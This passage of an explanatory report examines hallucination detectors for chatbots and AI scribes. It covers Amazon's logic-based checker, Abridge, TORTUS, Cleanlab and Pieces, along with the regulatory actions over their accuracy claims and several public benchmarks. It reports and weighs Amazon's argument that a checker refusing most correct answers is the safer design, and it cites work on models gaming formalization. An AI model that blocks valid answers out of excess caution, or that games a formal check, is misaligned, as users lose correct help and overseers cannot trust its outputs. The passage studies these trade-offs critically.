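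Without credits, the visit costs 35 cents too much:

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75

With credits, the fee before tax rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9:

(38.125 − 15 + 9) × 1.10 ≈ $35.34

The senior can therefore get in with six cents to spare. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, used as LLM judges, both rated the chatbot's answer valid. They considered the credits but dismissed them because of the smaller discount.

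The result also depends on how the language model translated "final expense". The calculation above taxes only what the visitor spends. If the park taxes the whole $38.125 fee, including the part paid with credits, the visit costs $35.94 and the chatbot is right. The solver applies whichever reading is in the rules, so someone who knows the policy has to check that it is the one the park intended.

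### Results on 1,689 decisions

An and colleagues built the main test from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They used 377 valid answers and 186 bad items. Of the bad items, 14 were questions that the documents can't answer, and the rest were valid answers edited to remove a necessary condition, reverse the claim or merge contradictory conditions. Nobody vetted the policy models for this test. An and colleagues ran all 563 items three times because language models can translate the same text differently each time.

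| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answer | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Bad answer | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

An and colleagues' main measure is "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The checker's soundness was 99.4% (1 − 10/1,689). It approved 1.8% of the bad answers, for a catch rate of 98.2%. It approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, for a false alarm rate of 85.1%. Its accuracy was 42.4%.

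Refusing to approve an answer never lowers soundness, even when the answer is valid, so a program that rejected every answer would score 100%. A program that approved every answer would score 67%, because only a third of the answers in the test are bad, and one that approved 3% of answers at random would score 99%. The score also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, approving all of them would give 99% soundness.

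Still, the checker did much better than chance. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were bad. Approving 179 answers at random would have let through about 59 bad ones. The table below compares the checker with some of the other methods and with the two trivial strategies.

| Method | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |
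| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 37.4% |
| Amazon's checker, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Three LLM judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| MiniCheck | 195 | 954 | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 274 | 991 | 83.8% | 75.5% |
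| Approve everything | 558 | 1,131 | 67.0% | 67.0% |

Only Amazon's checker and LINC, an academic method that also translates text into logic, met An and colleagues' target of 99% soundness. LINC failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for Amazon's checker. SelfCheckGPT, the sampling method described earlier, had the highest accuracy but approved about a fifth of the bad answers.

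The single LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, is probably the most useful comparison for a buyer. It approved nearly four times as many valid answers as Amazon's checker and nearly five times as many invalid ones. Its approvals were almost as reliable, with 7.3% wrong against 5.6% of the checker's. More capable models released since then should improve both the judge and Amazon's translations.

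An and colleagues also gave three LLM judges the machine-made rules in place of the policy document. On a slightly smaller set of decisions, the judges' soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, and they approved 24.7% of the valid answers. Their soundness was close to the full product's, and they approved more valid answers without using a solver. Some of the product's caution may therefore come from restating the policy as rules rather than from the logical proof.

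The test is smaller than its number of decisions implies because each item was run three times. The 10 wrong approvals could have come from as few as four of the 186 bad items or as many as ten. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanical edits may not resemble the errors language models actually make, and they leave testing on natural errors to future work. They also haven't released their edited dataset, so other researchers can't rerun the test.

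### The advertised 99%

When AWS launched the product in August 2025, it claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). In the published test, the checker recognised about 15 of every 100 correct responses, whereas a buyer would probably take the claim to mean that it recognises about 99.

Other readings of "accuracy" don't fit the test results much better. Ordinary accuracy was 42.4%, and 94.4% of approvals were right. Soundness is the only measure in An and colleagues' table that exceeds 99%. AWS doesn't define "accuracy" in the launch notice, and "up to" could refer to a better result on some other test.

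AWS didn't change the wording of its accuracy claim when the detailed results came out. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of the paper on November 12, 2025, and reported soundness above 99% in the abstract. AWS repeated the accuracy claim nine days later in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), and again in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), where it also contrasted the product's "mathematical guarantees" with "probabilistic testing".

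According to VentureBeat, AWS also claimed that the checker could catch nearly 100% of all hallucinations. This is closer to the published result, in which the checker caught 98.2% of the bad answers. But a program that rejected every answer would catch 100%, so the catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

The claimed guarantees hold for one part of the process. If the solver returns "valid", the translated conclusion follows from the translated rules and premises. But language models do the translating, and they can get it wrong. AWS did not mention this when it announced the preview in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) and wrote that its tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". AWS has since extended the approach to AI agents with a service called Greenlight, which Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, describes as part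 of a push for "provable trust".

### Amazon's case for refusing so often

An and colleagues considered measuring precision, the chance that an approved answer is right. They chose soundness instead because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. Soundness gives that likelihood, at least for a mix of answers like the one in the test. They concede that it rewards a checker for refusing, so they also report the share of valid answers approved.

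They also argue that a refusal is a deferral rather than a failure. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer "you qualify at 0% interest", the bank may have to honour the offer or deal with a complaint. If the checker refuses to approve a correct answer, the software can revise it or pass the customer to staff, so the customer waits longer but doesn't get false information. On this view, a low approval rate is acceptable because staff can rely on the answers that pass and have fewer to review.

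Whether this is a good trade depends on what a wrong approval costs. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 3% are wrong. At the rates in the test, Amazon's checker would approve about 5 of the 300 wrong answers and 1,450 of the 9,700 right ones. The single LLM judge would approve about 26 wrong answers and 5,330 right ones. Amazon's checker would therefore avoid 21 wrong approvals but refuse nearly 3,900 more right answers, or about 185 for each wrong approval avoided. If each refusal takes two minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, the bank would spend about $370 to avoid each wrong approval. A wrong promise about a mortgage rate could easily cost more, but a wrong answer about a replacement card probably wouldn't.

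Automatic revision could reduce the number of refusals that reach staff. When the checker doesn't approve an answer, it gives a reason, which a language model can use to revise the answer. In the park example, the model could change "No, $35.40 is not enough" to "Not unless you buy credits". An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the rules. The share of answers the checker approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

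That is a large improvement, but the checker itself was also the measure of which revised answers were valid, and it still hadn't approved 54% of them. Revision helped less on the main test set, where the policies were unvetted, raising approvals from 10.5% to 19.2% in three rounds and to 23.6% after ten. Results also varied by the kind of refusal. Within five rounds, the language model fixed 83% of answers that began as "invalid" and 69% of those that began as "satisfiable", but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of the "impossible" ones. An and colleagues found that for ambiguous or missing translations, changing the policy model works better than changing the answer.

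Every revision also gives a bad answer another chance of being approved. If a bad answer had a 1.8% chance of approval at each check, independently of the others, its chance of being approved at least once in four checks would be about 7%. Real checks aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. The one comparison with human labels is encouraging. Of the 14 questions the documents can't answer, Amazon's checker eventually approved a revised answer to one. Three LLM judges voting together approved answers to nine, and the other three methods approved answers to all 14.

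Revision takes time too. A single check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because three language models translate the text. An answer that needs three revisions goes through four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds in total, plus the time to write each new version. A customer on live chat might prefer to talk to a person right away.

### The vetted airline policy

The best result in the paper comes from a test on Ryanair's refund policy. An and colleagues compared an automatic translation of the policy with one that people had spent several hours correcting. They used 62 test items, 44 valid and 18 invalid. Some were copied from the policy, a language model wrote others, and three people wrote the rest.

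| Policy model | Bad answers approved (of 18) | Valid answers approved (of 44) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not vetted | 2 | 11 (25.0%) | 96.8% |
| Vetted | 0 | 20 (45.5%) | 100% |

One error concerned passengers denied boarding. The policy first states that a passenger who doesn't travel on a flight that operated gets no refund, and it lists exceptions later, including denied boarding. The automatic translation turned the general rule and this exception into two conflicting rules. When a test answer correctly stated that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the checker returned "impossible" and listed both rules, which showed the reviewers what to fix. Other problems were in the policy itself. For example, it offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who still took the flight qualifies, which only someone at the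 airline can settle.

Vetting clearly helped, but 18 bad answers are too few to show that wrong approvals are rare. By the exact form of the rule of three, a checker that approved none of the 18 could still have a true miss rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence. The reviewers had also used some of the test items while correcting the policy, and only about a third were new to them. If that third included six of the bad answers, the same calculation would allow a miss rate of up to 39% on new questions. To support 99% soundness at the same confidence level, An and colleagues would need about 300 decisions without a wrong approval.

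### Translation errors and outside tests

An and colleagues report that their software has difficulty translating numerical tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions and ambiguous pronouns, among other things. All four are common in regulated firms' documents.

A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy model has variables for. AWS gives the example of a student writing "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy accepts doctors' notes and has no variable for forged ones, the checker may approve the statement. Similarly, a chatbot could state a refund rule correctly, add an invented phone number, and still get "valid" for the rule.

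No outside group appears to have published a large test of the product. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) reports 94.7% correct answers from a financial system that uses rules made by Automated Reasoning checks. However, both authors work for AWS, and they put the rules in the model's prompt instead of using them to check its answers.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested the same general design on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Language models translated each clause and a statement about it into logic, and a solver then decided whether the statement followed from the clause. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the translator, about 4% of all decisions were wrong approvals, compared with about 21% when the same model judged the text directly. By Amazon's measure, soundness rose from about 79% to 96%. With the other four models as translators,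 wrong approvals ranged from 1.4% to 13.6%. These results support Amazon's view that a solver makes a checker more cautious, but none of the five models reached 99% soundness. Wang and colleagues did not use Amazon's three-way translation check, which might have improved the figures.

Their work also suggests that Amazon's checker refuses so many good answers because it requires proof, while a professional would accept many answers without it. When they relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 statements that the original dataset counted as following from the contract no longer did. For example, one contract limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might conclude that the recipient can use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this follows logically only if the agreement states the purpose.

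AWS researchers have also studied translations that look right but are wrong. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, which shares several authors with Amazon's paper, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 translations by language models. In 260 of them, the solver gave the expected verdict although the translation was not logically equivalent to the reference version. For example, a translation that reverses a "greater than" sign can still give the right verdict on one question, then fail on the next. Comparing five translations helped identify the faulty ones (AUROC 0.863) but did not find them all. Amazon's product relies on a similar comparison. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) makes the same general point, that formal systems guarantee the proof but not the translation.

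Translation remains difficult even for models trained to do it. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, another paper with AWS authors, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, for the task. On a public set of logic problems, its first attempt matched the reference 44.1% of the time, up from 15.6% before fine-tuning. Commercial services can use larger models, and this result is weak evidence of how accurate those are.

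The closest thing to an outside test of the product itself is a small trial by tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS, described in *The cure?* The trial used a fictional company that insures people against mythical creatures and limits cover to 50 zombies per incident. The checker approved the answer that basic insurance would not cover 51 zombies, but in a second run it returned "translation ambiguous" for the same answer. tecRacer says the two runs used identical data, but the printed question has "plans to hold" in the first and "plans to held" in the second, so a typing error rather than chance may have caused the different result. Either cause would matter to a bank, since its customers also make typing errors.

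In another of tecRacer's examples, a customer keeps 5 vampires and 10 zombies together, and the answer being checked is that a basic policy covers them. The company's rules forbid keeping vampires and zombies in the same area and limit cover to 4 vampires per household, so the answer appears to break both. The checker returned "satisfiable" when it should have returned "invalid". It didn't approve the answer, but its verdict would have indicated to a chatbot revising its reply that the customer might be covered.

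## Vendors' accuracy claims and what stands behind them

Amazon published the raw counts for its checker, so a buyer can work out what the advertised "99%" leaves out. Few vendors publish that much. The table below lists seven claims by five companies. The figures for the two AI scribe companies come from Abridge's white paper and TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell*. Meng and Kong give the figure for Cleanlab. Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, announced the first of its two figures in a press release and used the second in later marketing. Both figures are older than the others, but the second led to a legal case.

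| Claim | Test data | Who labelled it | Errors | Catch rate and false alarms both given? | Compared with | Data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abridge: catches 97% of unsupported claims | Over 10,000 "realistic" encounters | Physicians, at least in part | Planted, at least in part | Catch rate only | GPT-4o, 82% | No |
| TORTUS: removes 92.7% of detected hallucinations | Over 150,000 live consultations | Its own detector | Natural | Neither | – | No |
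| TORTUS: 86% of notes free of hallucinations | 50 GP consultations | Not stated | Natural | Neither | Three rival scribes, 36% to 74% | No |
| Cleanlab: AUROC of 0.91 | Four question-answering datasets | Not stated | Not stated | Neither | Five other methods, 0.53 to 0.78 | Yes |
| AWS: "up to 99% accuracy" | Not stated; its published test used 563 items | Dataset labels and AWS's edits | Mostly planted | Only in the research paper | 13 other set-ups | Edited version not released |
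| Pieces, 2023: severe hallucination rate below 0.1% | Live hospital summaries | AI screening and human review | Natural | Neither | – | No |
| Pieces, by 2024: below 1 in 100,000 | Live hospital summaries | An AI screen, then a physician | Natural | Neither | – | No |

### Abridge's 97%

Abridge released its white paper in August 2025, when more than 150 health systems were using its scribe, according to HLTH's *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (2025). The company grades each claim in a draft note by how well the transcript supports it. The examples below extend the metformin consultation, and only the "diabetes" example comes from Abridge.

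| Support level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | Matches the transcript without meaningful assumptions | "Continue metformin" |
| Reasonable inference | Most clinicians would confidently infer it | "Diabetes" |
| Questionable inference | Plausible, but so are other readings | "Diabetes well controlled" |
| Unmentioned | Nothing in the transcript points to it | "Allergic to penicillin" |
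| Contradiction | Conflicts with the transcript | "Stop metformin" |

Claims that lack direct support also get a severity grade. An error is major if most clinicians would expect it to harm care or would see a real chance of substantial harm. It is moderate if some effect on care is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and minimal if it would make little or no difference. Abridge ranks subtle dose errors among the most serious because readers can easily overlook them. The halved paracetamol dose that Fox and colleagues found would count as a contradiction. Clinicians might disagree about its severity, because too little paracetamol leaves a patient in pain but rarely does lasting damage.

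Abridge trained its detector, a language model built for this one task, on over 50,000 examples from public hallucination datasets on general subjects and from clinical transcripts, health records and sample notes. Abridge illustrates the correction step with a patient who says they take Prozac, then remembers that it is Lexapro. The draft note lists Prozac, and the software changes it to Lexapro. A simple word search would have missed the error because "Prozac" appears in the transcript.

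On one of Abridge's internal benchmarks, its system caught 97% of unsupported claims and OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 82%. Abridge concludes that GPT-4o misses six times as many, because it missed 18% and Abridge's system missed 3%. The same results also show that Abridge's system caught about 18% more unsupported claims than GPT-4o (97 ÷ 82 ≈ 1.18). The ratio of misses is arguably more useful to a hospital, because missed errors are the ones that reach the clinician, but it is sensitive to rounding. Catch rates of 96.5% and 82.4% would round to the same published figures and give a ratio of about 5, while 97.4% and 81.5% would give about 7.

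More seriously, Abridge gives no false alarm rate. Suppose 200 claims in a batch of 10,000 are unsupported and the detector catches 97% of them. Two thirds of its flags would be right if its false alarm rate were 1%, but only about one in six if it were 10%. GPT-4o might also have reached 97% with a stricter prompt, though with more false alarms, so the two catch rates alone can't show which detector is better.

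False alarms can do more damage here than in a product that only highlights text, because Abridge's software edits the draft before the clinician reviews it. If the correction system fails to overrule a false alarm, it may delete a true statement or change it into a false one. It could also overrule a correct flag. Abridge doesn't report how often either happens, or whether the 97% counts errors flagged or errors fixed.

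The benchmark includes claims that Abridge altered to make them unsupported, so at least some of its errors are planted. The detector that Chen and colleagues tested did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones. Abridge's detector may hold up better, since the company has plenty of real notes to learn from, but it publishes no catch rate for natural errors in live notes. It also doesn't break down the missed 3% by severity, so those misses could be mostly harmless wording or mostly wrong doses.

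Abridge mentions over a thousand hours of annotation and validation by board-certified physicians. Even if the physicians had spent all of that time on this benchmark, a thousand hours across 10,000 encounters would be six minutes each. Clinical Trials Arena reported that in a study by UMass Amherst and the health AI company Mendel, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. Those summaries may have been harder to check, but six minutes leaves little time to compare a whole note with its transcript. The same study found that Mendel's own detector tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations, a kind of result that Abridge's paper doesn't report.

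Comparing Abridge's detector with GPT-4o also favors the product. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and a hospital choosing a detector today would want to know how Abridge's compares with a well-prompted current model at the same false alarm rate.

Abridge does monitor live notes in other ways. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, an earlier Abridge white paper by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes blinded comparisons in which clinicians judge notes from the old and new versions of the system. Abridge then releases the new version to a small group of specially trained users before everyone else, and tracks edits and star ratings. English-language notes averaged 4.3 out of 5 stars over three months. These checks should expose a bad update, but a clinician who overlooks a wrong dose won't correct it or lower the rating because of it.

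Oberst and colleagues also report that Abridge's speech recognition had a word error rate of 12.7% and captured 97.0% of medical terms on one internal benchmark. Many of the wrong words are probably harmless, but the transcripts that the detector relies on were missing 3% of medical terms. Abridge's software can also consult the patient's health record, which may expose some of these errors, but the record won't help with something the patient mentioned for the first time.

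Abridge writes that "No guardrail is perfect". Clinicians must review every note before it enters the health record, and they can click through to the evidence for each statement. Abridge concludes that the software and the review together ensure factual accuracy, but it reports no test of how many of the remaining errors clinicians catch. It also notes that people make mistakes in medical records, citing a review that found errors in 47 of 48 studies. That is a fair argument for trying AI scribes, but comparing them with people also requires the error rate in Abridge's finished notes.

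### TORTUS and Cleanlab

TORTUS tested its software on naturally occurring errors, which should make the results more relevant to a hospital. Its detector found unsupported statements in over 150,000 live consultations, and a correction system called The Shell then proposed deleting or rewriting them. TORTUS reports that The Shell removed 92.7% of the 193,410 detected hallucinations and raised the share of hallucination-free notes from 34% to 86%.

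TORTUS uses the same automated checks to find errors and to judge whether corrections worked, so these figures leave out any error the checks miss. If a set of notes contained 1,000 hallucinations and the detector found 800, removing 92.7% of those would leave 58, plus the 200 it missed. The true reduction would be 74%, but TORTUS would still report 92.7%. Likewise, a "hallucination-free" note is one in which the detector found nothing.

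The Shell's simplest mode removes every flagged passage, which makes the score easier to achieve. TORTUS acknowledges that this may also remove some clinical context, but it doesn't report how many correct statements the software deleted.

The Shell ran in the background during this test and clinicians received the uncorrected notes, although the headline of TORTUS's article describes the improvement as "in production". TORTUS doesn't store notes or transcripts, which is good for privacy but means outsiders can't recheck the results. By the company's own count, nearly 14% of notes still had unsupported content after correction, yet it promises that "no unsupported content makes it into the final note".

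TORTUS also compared its notes with those of three rivals on 50 general practice consultations. It reported that 86% of its own notes were free of hallucinations, compared with 74% for Tandem, 66% for Heidi and 36% for Nabla. The six-note gap between TORTUS and Tandem could be due to chance. TORTUS says it used consistent detection criteria but does not say who or what applied them. If it used its own detector, the comparison favoured TORTUS, because The Shell had already edited TORTUS's notes to pass that detector's checks.

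TORTUS staff have done large-scale manual checking before. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to classify errors in AI-written notes, and TORTUS reports that the study's manual evaluation covered 12,999 sentences. The study tested GPT-4 and didn't measure The Shell. A similar check of notes that The Shell had passed would show what it misses. For example, if clinicians found no hallucinations in 300 of these notes, chosen at random, TORTUS could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of passed notes contain one.

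Cleanlab's test is easier to examine because its four datasets, which cover finance, biomedicine, science and reasoning, are public. Meng and Kong report an average AUROC of 0.91 for Cleanlab's detector, compared with 0.78 for an LLM judge and 0.70 for the next method. But a bank has to choose a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure performance at any single threshold. If the scores of good and bad answers formed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 could catch 90% of bad answers while flagging about 27% of good ones, or catch about 60% while flagging 5%. Real scores won't follow those curves exactly, but an AUROC of 0.91 is still hard to reconcile with Meng and Kong's assurance that users see only accurate and verified responses.

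### Pieces and one error in 100,000

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. The top of the press release gives the same rate as "<.001", without a percent sign. The company guaranteed the rate in its contracts and expected to reduce it to less than one severe error per million summaries.

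By 2024 Pieces was advertising a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two rates are equal, and they are a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure, allowing up to 10 severe hallucinations in a million summaries instead of 1,000. Pieces had said that its error rate was improving rapidly, so the improvement may be real, but the new claim needs far more evidence than the old one.

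By the rule of three, supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations. Supporting the 2023 claim would have taken only 3,000. If reviewers found one severe error, the later claim would require about 474,000 summaries. Pieces had generated over 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, so it had enough output to test, but reviewing 300,000 at five minutes each would take one physician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

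A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picked summaries at random and had an "adversarial AI" compare them with the medical records. If this AI suspected a severe hallucination, a physician reviewed the summary and corrected any error. This is a sensible use of physicians' time, but the resulting rate leaves out every error the AI missed. If the AI caught half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate would be twice the measured one.

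Measuring the AI's own catch rate using naturally occurring errors would be very slow. If severe hallucinations really occurred once in 100,000 summaries, Pieces would need about 10 million summaries to collect 100 cases. The summaries also weren't independent, because the million in the 2023 announcement averaged about 14 per patient, and an error about a patient could recur from one summary to the next.

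Texas challenged the figure under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law that also covered these sales to hospitals. The Texas Attorney General announced the settlement on September 18, 2024, in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*. Paxton alleged that Pieces' metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to Pieces at the time. The announcement doesn't include an error rate from the state, so the case doesn't establish the true rate.

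Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that the agreement does not mention product safety and that no evidence showed any risk to the public. It also pointed out that the industry had no common system for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries. This last point is a good one, because a "severe" hallucination rate depends on what counts as severe, and each company could choose its own definition.

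Under its settlement with the Texas Attorney General, Pieces must explain what any accuracy metric it advertises means and how it calculated the result. It can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). The agreement also bans misleading or unsubstantiated statements about accuracy and testing. Pieces must tell customers the type of training data, the intended use and the known risks, including any reasonably foreseeable misuse.

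Pieces paid no fine, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). Its duties under the settlement run through 2029 (Rangel, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, 2024), though Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces could ask to end them after a year. Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and built its note-writing software into a product called SmarterNotes (Dallas Innovates, *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*).

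The agreement binds only Pieces, but its disclosure rule would improve most of the claims in the table. AWS would have to define "accuracy", and TORTUS would have to state beside its 86% figure that the counts came from its own detector. The rule wouldn't necessarily make Abridge publish a false alarm rate, because a company can define its catch rate and describe the measurement without mentioning false alarms.

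### The Workado case

The closest federal precedent concerns software that detects AI-written text. Workado advertised that its detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2025 that the company lacked evidence for the claim. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, but customers were submitting marketing text, and the model was about 53% accurate on non-academic text.

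A hallucination detector could fail in the same way if its vendor tested it on encyclopedia articles but sold it for clinical notes, or tested it on planted errors but sold it to catch natural ones. Under the FTC's reasoning, a company selling any kind of detector needs evidence that it performs as advertised on the material customers will use it to check.

The FTC described its 53% figure inconsistently. In its announcement, it calls the figure the detector's accuracy on "general-purpose content" and compares the product to a coin toss. In the analysis, the figure is the accuracy on AI-generated non-academic text. If the test used only AI-generated text, 53% is the share of that text the detector caught, and the detector was no better than a coin toss only if it also flagged about half of human writing.

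The FTC voted 3-0 to approve the final order against Workado, which Hudson Cook's *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* dates to August 21, 2025. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its AI content detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. Under the terms the FTC proposed, it must also describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

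Workado did not admit wrongdoing, CyberScoop reported, but it had to send customers an FTC-drafted letter about the settlement. It paid no monetary penalty, according to Benesch. As with Pieces, the unsupported figure led mainly to embarrassment and paperwork in the short term.

The order sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor may sell a detector that catches 60% of errors if it describes the product honestly. The order also does not specify how much testing is enough. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about both testing and training. For a hallucination detector, a reasonable standard would include tests on natural errors from the customer's sector and a false alarm rate, but no regulator has specified this in either case.

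### Enforcement since Workado

The Pieces case still appears to be the only public enforcement action over an advertised hallucination rate. But the FTC brought more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026). Many of the most recent cases involve marketing to other businesses, so consumer-protection law may also apply when a vendor sells to a hospital or bank.

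Fleischaker also describes cases in which the FTC charged companies that supplied others with deceptive marketing material. A detector vendor could face the same risk if it gave an AI scribe company an unsupported catch rate to use in sales pitches. Everything-PR (2026) notes, however, that the largest judgments in the main group of FTC AI cases came from promises about earnings rather than product accuracy.

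Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach" in which the FTC now does less to police what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about it. In line with this approach, the FTC proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026, under which hallucinations do not by themselves violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, because they come from the limits of the technology rather than a choice to work against users. Under this reasoning, a vendor that advertises a made-up hallucination rate could still violate Section 5, even though a chatbot's invented mortgage rate would not by itself be a violation.

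The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general urged the FTC not to adopt the statement. Most of their objections concern bias and the power of states to regulate AI, but they also warn against such a broad exemption for hallucinations. They argue that as the technology improves, developers may be able to reduce hallucinations through design choices. A company that left out an effective detector to save money would then find it harder to blame its errors on the limits of the technology.

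## Public benchmarks for hallucination detectors

Most of the vendors' tests described above are private. A public benchmark is a published set of model outputs, each with its source text and a label for whether it contains a hallucination. Anyone can run a detector on it and count the misses and false alarms. Vendors often cite HaluEval, RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact, HaluBench and FaithBench. These benchmarks differ widely in how their hallucinations were produced, and a detector can do extremely well on one and badly on another.

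### How the benchmarks were built

Most of the errors in *HaluEval* are deliberate. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and ChatGPT's wrong answer is "Labour Party". ChatGPT wrote two wrong versions of each answer and then picked the more convincing one. This produced 30,000 errors in question answering, dialogue and summaries. Each is labelled a hallucination because ChatGPT was told to write a wrong answer, even if what it wrote was correct.

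HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT answers to general requests. Three people labelled each answer and found hallucinations in 19.5%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.811, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But Li and colleagues kept only the requests on which ChatGPT's answers varied most, so 19.5% is probably higher than ChatGPT's usual rate at the time.

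Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected naturally occurring errors for *RAGTruth* by giving six models from 2023 three ordinary tasks: answering a question from web passages, describing a restaurant or bar from its Yelp data, and summarising a news article. People then marked the unsupported words in all 17,790 answers. In one answer, a model wrote that 3D ultrasounds give the best pictures between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, but its source gives 24 to 30 weeks.

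Two people labelled each RAGTruth answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated. A third person reviewed large differences. Given how common hallucinations are in the set, 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, close to HaluEval's. Niu and colleagues count a true statement as a hallucination if the source doesn't mention it, so RAGTruth tests groundedness.

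LLM-AggreFact combines ten older datasets. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, chose datasets in which people had labelled individual claims, mostly written by language models that had not been prompted to make errors. One dataset consists of claims from Wikipedia. They left out HaluEval because its errors are "unnatural". The sources range from news to council meetings, and the share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% to 77%. Each dataset had its own annotators and rules, so there is no single figure for annotator agreement. Partly supported claims count as unsupported.

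HaluBench comes from Patronus AI, which also makes the Lynx detector. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 15,000 samples from real-world domains. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) groups it with benchmarks whose errors were written by a language model. But the results in Patronus AI's *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)* have separate columns for HaluEval and RAGTruth, so the set mixes HaluEval's planted errors with RAGTruth's natural ones, and an overall score combines two quite different tests.

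FaithBench has 750 summaries of the same 75 articles, written by ten models from around 2024. Its creators picked articles on which existing detectors often disagreed, as *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains. A detector that scores low on FaithBench may therefore do better on ordinary summaries.

| Benchmark | Size | Errors | Models that wrote the text | Agreement between annotators |
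|---|---|---|---|---|
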